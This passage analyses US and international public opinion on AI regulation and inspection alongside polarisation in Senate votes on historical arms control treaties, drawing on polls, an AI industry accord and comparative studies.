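Republicans and Democrats diverge on questions that involve other countries. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, from 15 to 18 May. It asked whether regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation, and whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. The table compares the answers with those to another Maryland question, on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire on targets without human control.

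| | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the public interest before innovation (Fox News, 2026) | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI (Fox News, 2026) | 51 | about 60 | about 40 |
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it (Maryland, 2025) | 74 | 77 | 75 |

The first two rows report answers from the same people in the same week, so a difference between samples cannot explain why the party gap grew from six points to about twenty. Many Republicans evidently want strict rules but want the US government to make them alone. Another 49 per cent of all voters chose acting independently. Almost nobody was undecided, but only because the question offered two answers, so someone who wanted American rules first and a treaty later had to pick one.

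The Maryland result looks quite different, for several possible reasons. Kull's group asked about a particular treaty, so respondents could favour it without giving up American independence in general. Respondents had also read arguments on both sides. Sixty to 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies who kept such weapons would gain the upper hand, but 74 to 81 per cent found the arguments for it convincing. The sample came from online panels that people volunteer to join, with a response rate of 7.9 per cent. Finally, people may dislike killer robots more than chatbots. An international experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, supports this last explanation, because its respondents preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for policing or the workplace.

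Support for the treaty had fallen from 81 per cent in 2024. The published question did not specify how the agency would enforce the ban, so respondents may not have pictured its staff inspecting an American factory in person.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. Asked to rate the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems on a ten-point scale, 48 per cent gave the highest score. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight and none of the above.

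"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked the multinational or the public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans regard international bodies as trusted overseers. They treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list to run such a system. The phrase "manage and operate" is a larger problem, because an inspector need not operate what it inspects. The IAEA, for example, does not operate power stations. A respondent could sensibly want American companies to keep running their models while an international agency inspected them, but the survey had no option for that view.

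In the survey, people's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 per cent higher for each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring. Their odds of choosing the US government were about 14 per cent higher for each extra point of worry about Chinese leadership in AI, but this worry had no clear effect on the multinational option.

Other polls find that many people care about both AI safety and competition with China. According to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 81 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading in innovation, and 69 per cent said competing with China in AI was important. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults of all parties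 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Americans were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind.

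This last question assumes that the United States would slow down while others might not. An inspection agreement is meant to remove that risk by having both sides slow down and check each other. None of these pollsters offered respondents that option, so the answers probably understate how many people would accept a pause that China also observed. They could instead overstate it, since people told about mutual inspection would have to consider whether it would work.

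The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, although Republicans still wanted to concentrate on limiting its rise.

### Opinion in other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features were varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

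Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that favoured it about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The advantage of international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The American result is consistent with the even split in the Fox poll. Across the seven countries, people on the left and right did not differ in the kind of regulation they wanted, so the party gap in the Fox poll may be partly due to particular American arguments about cooperation with foreigners.

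The two countries with the strongest AI industries are the two whose publics did not prefer international rules. Most of the publics that did prefer them would mainly be agreeing to inspections of AI developers in other countries. Europe has very few companies that build frontier models, with France's Mistral as the main exception, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). The Chinese answers also need extra caution, because people in China may hesitate to say in a survey that they prefer an outside authority to their own government.

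Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In each country, 45 to 51 per cent thought AI was already advanced enough and wanted a pause, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted companies to continue. Among Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent did not, and nearly half thought the United States should not let other countries overtake it even if keeping the lead was risky. By contrast, Britain and Canada have less to give up because they are not in the lead, and Magyar Nemzet reports that 53 per cent of Britons and Canadians would accept their own country falling behind in exchange for safety.

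In Britain, Opinium found that 69 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37 per cent would pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed and 18 per cent would stop their development altogether. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, though this authority could have been purely national. Support ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. The interviews took place in spring 2024, so the alarms of 2026 cannot explain the result.

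### Foreign inspectors on home soil

None of these polls measured support for letting foreign or international inspectors into data centres or AI laboratories in the respondent's own country. The 2004 survey on biological laboratories did cover American sites, but it is weak evidence about AI, because the United States has more to lose commercially from AI inspections and the other party would most likely be China.

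The 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll is a poor measure of support for inspection, since many people who want independent standards also want the United States to act alone. The 51 per cent in the Fox poll is not a reliable measure either. Some of the people who favoured coordination may have been thinking of shared research or common standards and would object to inspectors. Others who preferred to act alone might accept inspectors in exchange for sending Americans to look inside Chinese data centres. Most Americans accepted Soviet inspectors on similar terms in 1987.

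To write a useful survey question about AI inspections, pollsters would tell respondents that the inspections were mutual, where the inspectors came from, and what they could see. They would also give the main objections, which are that inspectors might steal secrets and that China might train a model at a site they never inspected. Steven Kull's surveys at the University of Maryland already use this method for other treaties.

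How much voters care about the issue also matters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll came before the warnings of September, so more voters may now consider AI a priority. If they do not, a senator could vote against inspection with as little to fear from voters as those who rejected the test ban in 1999.

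### What people in the industry have offered

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned that AI systems would increasingly build their own successors. The signatories knew the technology well but had no authority to give anyone access to their employers' facilities.

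Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei promised to bring a team of outside evaluators into the company's offices, with desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. They would be free to publish their main findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's editing, and to report any access they did not get. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both expressed support within hours.

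This is more access than American inspectors had at the Votkinsk missile plant. But those inspectors had treaty rights, and the Soviet Union could not lawfully expel them over a report it disliked, whereas a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a special safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year, and suggests that Amodei's promise might last longer because it could help discourage legislators from intervening.

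Amodei has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. It would include compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause. At the end of that month, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This proposal also needs some form of verification, because each company would want to know whether its competitors were observing the limits.

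The chemical manufacturers who helped make their treaty acceptable had export sales to protect, but AI executives have less obvious commercial reasons to want outside inspection. One possible reason is that common rules would let a company slow down without losing ground to its rivals. Another is that established companies could use the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture". Large firms can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. The charge is weaker against the September promise, which applied only to Anthropic.

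### The White House accord

Trump first ordered a voluntary system, in June, under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

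Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring worked, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The conservative outlet The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from the accord that leaves room for firmer rules: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

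The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The agreed dates don't include a deadline for auditors to finish their work. The target for the board committees is softer, since the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says only that the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January.

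An auditor hired and paid by the company has some reason to be lenient, and the company could replace a strict one. Another government would learn little even from a strict audit, because the report goes to the company's own board. China would have no more reason to rely on it than the United States would have to rely on a Chinese company's auditor. The audits may still help in the long run. American companies would get used to showing outsiders their training runs and learn which secrets they could protect while doing so. Trial inspections served the same purpose for chemical plants in the 1980s.

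### Governments that want verification and governments with laboratories

On 21 September, eight days before the accord, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, along with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the leaders want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI systems pass certain levels of ability.

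The statement is not binding and does not say what those levels would be. Its main weakness is that major powers did not sign it, including the United States and China, where an inspectorate would do most of its work, and Britain and France. The UN majority for the Baruch Plan had the same weakness. Britain may not oppose the idea, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that week that international cooperation on AI would be "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

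China's reaction to the American proposals was hostile. Social Europe reports that Chinese officials described Amodei's plan as an American effort to contain China's AI development and keep the United States ahead. The Soviet Union similarly suspected American motives in 1946. A shared slowdown could preserve an American lead, whatever the intent. That gives China a reason to bargain over terms, and possibly a reason to refuse.

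Even if the Chinese government were willing, it would also have to decide which body was in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine bodies with an interest in the subject, including the internet regulator, the foreign ministry, the security ministries and the army, and says Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks. The article predicts that talks lasting at least one to two years would produce a mixture of technical channels and political supervision rather than a single arms control treaty. Argentina and Brazil also began with a working group, but they feared each other much less than the United States and China do.

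### The case against, and the new Congress

Trump's main objection is that new safeguards would slow American companies and help China. This is a serious argument against rules that bind only the United States, but a weaker one against an inspection agreement, since China would have to accept the same limits and let Americans check. The objection then becomes that China might hide a training run from inspectors, who do not yet have proven monitoring devices to rely on. Opponents of the 1987 missile treaty made the same complaint about unlisted sites, but a model would be easier to hide than a missile, because it would need no test flights and someone could carry a copy of its weights out of the building on a disk.

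Others doubt that the danger justifies any of this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group, told journalists that people's fear of AI was outpacing their experience of it. In support of his argument, Magyar Nemzet reports that a third of those surveyed had never used AI software or had used it very rarely. Inexperience may well explain some of the public's alarm, but it doesn't explain that of the employees who signed the July letter, who work with these systems every day.

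The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, argued that strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

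Those results help domestic oversight more than foreign inspection. Congress could turn the accord's promises into law and give auditors a legal right to enter, but only if Trump signed the bill or two-thirds of each house overrode his veto. Congress cannot negotiate with China, and a treaty would still need a president willing to sign it and Republican votes in the Senate. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump had handled it. Trump's task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

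## Public opinion, party cues and polarisation across the cases

Most Americans supported both the missile treaty that the Senate approved in 1988 and the test ban that it rejected in 1999. The table compares these and the other main cases. The poll figures come from differently worded questions, so small differences between them mean little. A dash marks a case without a comparable poll.

| Case | Public support | Elite consensus | Industry | Inspection terms | Outcome |
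| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Most who knew of the UN opposed giving it the bomb | None between Washington and Moscow | Baruch's plan protected private mining | International authority with inspectors | No agreement |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 61% | Broad, after promises to the military | Little role | None | Approved 80–19 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 72%, falling to 43% | Divided | Little role | None | Withdrawn from the Senate |
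| INF Treaty, 1987 | 72% | Broad, with some conservative opposition | Officials worried about missile makers' secrets | Listed sites, plus resident inspectors at one plant in each country | Approved 93–5, ended 2019 |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | — | Divided at first, then broad | Nuclear agencies took part | Mutual inspection, plus the IAEA | In force |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | — | Military in favour, Republicans split | Main trade group in favour | Routine and challenge inspections | Approved 74–26, in force |
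| Complete test ban, 1999 | 70% | Divided | Weapons laboratories had doubts | Inspection if 30 of 51 council members agree | Rejected 48–51 |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | 76–92% (asked in 2004) | Mostly opposed in Washington | Drug makers opposed random visits | Short visits, and investigations after a vote | Rejected by the United States |
| New START, 2010 | Majority | Military in favour, most Republican senators opposed | Little role | 18 inspections a year | Approved 71–26, expired 2026 |
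| Iran deal, 2015 | 56% or 38%, depending on the question | Divided by party | Little role | Daily access to Natanz, up to 24 days for disputed sites | United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | — | Broad at first, divided by 2020 | Little role | Observation flights only | United States left in 2020 |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | 86% for independent standards | Divided | Some companies offer audits and access | None agreed | No international agreement |

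Neither public support nor the amount of inspection does much to distinguish the successes from the failures. SALT II involved no inspectors and never reached a vote in the full Senate, while the Senate easily approved the INF Treaty, which stationed Soviet inspectors beside an American factory.

Elite consensus fits the outcomes better, but this is partly circular because historians may judge consensus by the outcome. The test ban treaty had prominent military and scientific supporters in 1999. If it had won another 18 votes, historians might now describe that support as a broad consensus with some dissent.

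Polarisation cannot be the only thing that stops agreements, because the 1946 plan failed before American opinion on arms control had split by party, and governments of both parties declined to pursue the biological protocol. Polarisation might still make failure more likely, but testing that would require a larger set of cases.

### Twenty-four treaty decisions

A political scientist compared 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. The United States supported a treaty in 15 of them and obstructed one in the other nine, by rejecting it, refusing to sign or withdrawing.

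The method, called qualitative comparative analysis, is meant for small numbers of cases. The researcher answers the same few yes-or-no questions about every case, groups the cases that have identical answers, and looks for combinations of answers that reliably go with one outcome. This does not show how much each factor adds, as a statistical regression would, but it allows for several different routes to the same result. The questions in this comparison were:

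- Was the president a Republican?
- Were conservative Republicans strong in the Senate? The measure multiplies the number of Republican senators by their average conservatism, and "strong" means roughly the level of 1995 or higher.
- Did the treaty lack reciprocity? It did if it gave a rival power better terms, left out a major power, or involved a country that both American parties agreed was breaking its commitments.
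- Had the Cold War ended?

Four combinations of answers account for 21 of the 24 decisions.

| American position | Combination | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstructed | Democratic president, reciprocity lacking | SALT II, the land mine ban (1997), the test ban (1999) |
| Obstructed | Republican president, strong Senate conservatives | Refusing the cluster bomb ban (2008), leaving the INF Treaty and Open Skies |
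| Supported | Democratic president, reciprocal treaty | New START |
| Supported | Republican president, weaker Senate conservatives, Cold War | The 1972 accords, the INF Treaty |

The three exceptions are the START I treaty of 1991, the Moscow Treaty that George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002, and Bush's decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. All three have the same four answers, so the method cannot explain why their outcomes differ.

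If these results are right, a Democratic president can, despite polarisation, still win approval for a treaty that senators consider fair, and a strong conservative group in the Senate is most dangerous to existing treaties when a Republican is president.

The reciprocity question is the weakest part of the comparison. The researcher classed the 1999 test ban as lacking reciprocity because Russia and China were supposedly unwilling to join, but both had signed it in 1996, and it could not take effect until both had ratified it. Senator Jim Inhofe, an opponent, complained that it would let adversaries test while Americans could not, but supporters disputed this. SALT II set equal limits for both sides and was classed as unreciprocal only because Americans thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan violated the spirit of the agreement. If senators call a treaty unfair partly because they dislike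 the president who signed it, this coding records their partisanship as a fault in the treaty.

The evidence on Republican presidents is thin too. Five obstructive decisions fit that combination, and Trump made four of them. One was his refusal to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which, as the researcher concedes, no American president would have signed. Trump also needed no Senate vote to leave the INF Treaty or Open Skies, so perhaps he would have left even with fewer conservatives in the Senate. The four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, but the actual decisions fall into only ten. The three exceptions share one of these, so the other 21 cases fall into only nine groups, which makes explaining them less impressive.

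The comparison reasonably leaves out executive agreements, which do not need approval by two-thirds of the Senate. But presidents often choose an executive agreement because they expect to lose in the Senate, so the omission removes cases like the Iran deal, where polarisation may have mattered most. The four conditions include neither public opinion nor inspection, so the results cannot show whether a popular treaty does better than an unpopular one, or whether inspectors make a treaty harder to approve.

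The researcher also mistakenly writes that the same Congress approved the chemical weapons treaty and rejected the test ban. The 105th Congress approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, and the 106th rejected the test ban in October 1999, after an election had replaced some senators. Republicans held 55 seats both times, so the comparison is still useful.

### How the parties voted

Party support for individual treaties is more direct evidence. Most of these percentages come from Kreps and colleagues and count only senators who voted. The figures for the chemical weapons treaty and New START come from the roll calls. We used the roll call for New START because the table by Kreps and colleagues puts Democratic support at 90 per cent, although all 26 votes against came from Republicans.

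| Treaty | Senate vote | Signed under | Democrats in favour (%) | Republicans in favour (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial test ban | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 83 | 76 |
| Missile defences | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 98 | 98 |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Reagan (R) | 98 | 91 |
| START I | 1992 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 98 | 88 |
| START II | 1996 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 100 | 91 |
| Chemical weapons | 1997 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 100 | 53 |
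| Complete test ban | 1999 | Clinton (D) | 100 | 7 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | George W. Bush (R) | 100 | 100 |
| New START | 2010 | Obama (D) | 100 | 33 |

Democrats have voted for nearly every treaty, regardless of which party's president signed it. Republican support has varied much more, and it was lowest for the two treaties that Democratic presidents signed after the Cold War. But in 1963, Republicans supported Kennedy's treaty almost as strongly as Democrats did.

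The votes of the 1990s are the most useful for separating dislike of a president from dislike of a treaty, because three in a row took place with Clinton in the White House and Republicans in control of the Senate. Ninety-one per cent of Republicans voted for START II, which would have made deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, so hostility to Clinton did not stop them from approving a treaty that Bush had negotiated. But Bush had also signed the chemical weapons treaty, and barely half of them supported it, so a Republican president's signature was not enough. The chemical treaty opened private companies to inspection and included countries that Republicans expected to cheat.

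The Moscow Treaty, a short agreement Bush signed in 2002, is a poor test of whether Republicans accept verification. It had no inspection system of its own, so conservatives could support it without giving up much.

Roll calls also leave out the treaties that presidents never bring to a vote. Across 33 Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020, the share of senators voting against shows no clear upward trend, although it was significantly higher under Democratic presidents. Polarisation may still have mattered, because a president who expects to lose will usually wait, so a more hostile Senate can produce fewer votes instead of more defeats. In 2013, Obama signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, six months after 28 Republican senators had declared their opposition. The Senate never voted on it, and Trump withdrew the American signature in 2019.

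### Fewer treaties and weaker ones

A 2026 doctoral dissertation examines 86 American nuclear agreements between 1948 and 2024, from their creation to their end. They include arms control agreements and promises to defend allies. As polarisation rose, the United States made fewer agreements, used political commitments more often in place of treaties, and left existing agreements sooner.

The president's party made no significant difference in any of the statistical models. This contradicts a common belief among nuclear policy specialists that only Republicans can make new agreements. Republican control of government reduced the chance that an agreement would reach ratification. In interviews, senior practitioners blamed both parties. They said Democrats negotiate but resist the military build-up that would give them something to bargain with, while Republicans carry out the build-up but resist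 negotiating.

The dissertation's results do not contradict the finding that Democratic presidents face more votes against their treaties. A president can lose more votes in the Senate and still complete as many agreements, by offering more in exchange for support or by avoiding the Senate. It is harder to tell whether polarisation has reduced the number of treaties. Congress has become more polarised fairly steadily since the 1970s, but over the same period the Soviet Union collapsed, China became a nuclear rival, and Russia began to violate agreements. All of these could also have reduced the number of treaties.

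Accounts differ on why Republicans opposed New START. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, which uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions, argues that ideology alone cannot explain the opposition and that polarisation and elections explain most of it. On this account, Obama won the vote because he waited until after the midterms, when a few moderate Republicans could support the treaty at less risk. Two days before the vote, Holmes and Perle (2010), who opposed the treaty, wrote in *On Arms Control, Learn from Reagan* that sceptics were asking only whether it served American security. They thought it would restrict missile defences and waste bargaining power over Russia.

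Both accounts could be true of different senators. Kreps and colleagues' model of the ratification premium implies that a vote against a treaty looks the same whether it comes from distrust of Russia or from a wish to see the president lose. The timing of the New START vote is better evidence of partisanship, because the military case for the treaty was the same before and after the election.

### What other countries conclude

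An agreement also depends on whether the other side thinks the United States will keep it. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about a book on the subject, Myrick (2026) argues that democracies have traditionally been reliable partners because elections and legislatures restrain their leaders. Polarisation weakens those restraints because voters care less about how a president enters or leaves an agreement, provided they like the policy, and Congress is less able to stop a president who acts alone.

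Myrick's main example is the Iran deal. Disagreement at home can help a negotiator if the opposition would accept some deal, because the negotiator can then tell the other side that Congress will not accept anything weaker. In 2015, Republican leaders wanted to block a deal more than they wanted better terms, and Senator Tom Cotton told Iran in an open letter that the next president could cancel whatever Obama signed.

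*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports an October 2018 survey of about 2,000 British adults that measured how foreigners react to American polarisation. Some respondents first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, others read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

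Reading about policy disagreement lowered willingness to join future agreements with the United States by about 0.18 points, and belief that it would be a reliable partner by 0.22. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect on agreement with any of the six statements. Neither text changed confidence that the United States would keep its existing promises. These effects are small, but a few sentences about American politics are unlikely to change many minds in Britain, where most people already have a view of the United States. Myrick's *Featured Graduate Student Research* describes a parallel experiment on 150 members of parliament that also found a negative effect.

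In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested how several features of American politics affected confidence in American nuclear promises among people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States. Which party held power made little difference, but political division reduced confidence. In *New cross-national survey data*, a notice about the published version from April 2026, Peace Research Center Prague stresses that polarisation among the American public damaged trust whichever party governed. If so, a change of president would not be enough to restore that trust.

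These experiments asked mostly about promises to protect friendly countries, whereas inspection agreements are usually between rivals. The evidence on rivals is thinner. Neither a survey experiment in China nor data on how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 gave robust evidence that American polarisation makes rivals more aggressive. But rivals pay attention to American politics when an agreement is at stake. After the Republicans won the House in November 2010, a committee of the Russian parliament suspended its work on New START, as World Politics Review's *The Midterms, New START and Obama's Nonproliferation Agenda* reported. Russia ratified the treaty in January 2011, after the US Senate had approved it, so the suspension was caution more than refusal. Iran went further in 2022, when it asked for assurances that no later US president would leave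 a revived deal.

Polarisation in other countries may matter as much as polarisation in the United States. Myrick points out that the United States is less divided over foreign policy than many other democracies, and names Israel, South Korea and Taiwan as places where security is more central to party politics. An inspection agreement with one of them could also face problems caused by polarisation in that country.

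### How firm public support is

The best recent evidence on arms control opinion comes from a survey by a Prague research group, published as *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024). The group surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its part in New START.

| Position | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans and independents (%) |
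| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiate a replacement for New START with Russia | about 86 | about 88 | about 84–85 |
| Negotiate a nuclear arms treaty with China | 88 | 93 | 84–85 |

The party gap among the public is far smaller than the gap in Senate votes on New START. But only 15 per cent of respondents said they knew what the treaty dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers explained it, 94 per cent called it important for American security. People who have just been told that a treaty limits Russian nuclear weapons are likely to call it important.

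The answers for and against talks with Russia add up to about 100 per cent, so the question apparently gave people no way to say they had no opinion. It also asked about negotiating rather than accepting a particular treaty, and it did not mention inspectors. As SALT II showed, people can favour talks and still turn against the resulting treaty.

When the researchers asked for the best argument against new talks, the most common answer was that the other country would cheat, chosen by 29 per cent for Russia and 39 per cent for China. Fewer, 19 per cent for Russia and 13 per cent for China, said that the Biden administration could not negotiate good terms. This answer is the most openly political, although it may reflect doubts about the administration's competence as well as dislike of Biden. Smetana and colleagues warn that support could change once politicians take sides, and that opponents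 could easily exploit the fear of cheating.

The same survey covered Britain, France, Germany and Poland, with 5,002 respondents in all. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report*, over 85 per cent in every country wanted a new treaty with Russia, and knowledge of the subject was limited everywhere. The combination of high support and limited knowledge is therefore not unique to Americans. Europeans would have less to accept, however, because a treaty like New START would not send inspectors to British or French nuclear bases.

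### What official messages can do

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested how far official opposition can move opinion on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, agreed in 2017, bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined. The experiment had 1,219 American participants. About 65 per cent of those who saw no message against the treaty wanted the United States to join. Others first read one of three official arguments against it, or a message about how other social groups viewed it.

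Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and got the same results.

| Message | Change in support (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| The United States needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 |
| The views of other social groups | −10.4 |
| The treaty would undermine the existing non-proliferation treaty | −8.4 |

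Either of the two strongest messages alone turned a clear majority into a minority. The most effective complaint was about verification, as one would expect from Gallagher's account of treaty opponents. The two weaker effects are less certain. When Daarstad and colleagues classified party supporters differently, both effects were about 8 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than that.

These messages contained reasons as well as the government's position, so the experiment cannot show how many people were following an authority and how many found the argument convincing. The differences between groups suggest the content mattered. Democrats reacted most to the argument about weak verification and Republicans to the argument about protection, although both arguments came from the same government. Women's support fell by 27.6 points after the message about protection, compared with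 7.5 points for men, but women started from a higher level.

The messages barely changed people's broader attitudes to nuclear weapons. Respondents could still dislike the weapons while turning against this treaty, just as Americans in 1979 continued to support arms control talks.

Steven Kull's surveys give a different impression because they present both sides. In 2004, support for the nuclear test ban barely changed after people read the arguments for and against it. A ban on nuclear weapons would require far more of the United States than a test ban, which explains some of the difference. But the contrast also suggests that majority support is much easier to erode when nobody defends the agreement. The biological protocol was in that position in Washington, where both parties' administrations had lost interest and few influential people had a reason to argue for it.

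Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a foreign crisis under either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's candidate and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. The crises did not involve inspection, and a treaty leaves more time for argument than a crisis does. But if party loyalty affects views of agreements in the same way, the partisan gap over coordinating with other countries on AI could narrow or reverse once a president of either party had signed an agreement.

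### Do senators follow their voters?

Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, tested whether opinion in each state predicted senators' votes. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly. Jeong used 2,809 poll responses on New START to estimate how support varied with age, sex, race, education and state characteristics, then applied those estimates to each state's population.

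Support for the treaty ranged from about 57 per cent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 per cent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Senators from more supportive states were more likely to vote for it, but state opinion had no separate effect once Jeong accounted for senators' general ideology. The same was true of the 1999 test ban. Jeong concludes that voters influence treaties indirectly, by electing senators who share their outlook, so a conservative senator who follows personal ideology still represents a conservative state.

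That conclusion is too generous to the senators. By Jeong's own estimates, most people in every state supported New START, so all 26 senators who voted against it were opposing a majority at home. They may have been responding to weaker support in their states, or to Republican voters in particular. The link between state opinion and senators' ideology is also partly a product of the method, because Jeong used each state's past vote for Republican presidential candidates to estimate its support for the treaty. A state that votes Republican tends to get a lower estimate and to have a more conservative senator.

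Jeong also looked for signs that voters followed their leaders. On 16 November 2010 Jon Kyl, the Republicans' main negotiator on New START, said he did not think the Senate could finish work on it that year. CNN had polled just before, and did so again a month later. Republican support dropped from 59 to 50 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant, and it only returned support to its April level. Jeong takes this as evidence that Republicans did not follow Kyl.

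More likely, few of them heard him, since most Americans knew little or nothing about the treaty. Those who were listening also heard former Republican secretaries of state recommend the treaty. The result shows that a disagreement among leaders did not move opinion much when it received little public attention, but it is weak evidence of what a widely publicised disagreement would do.

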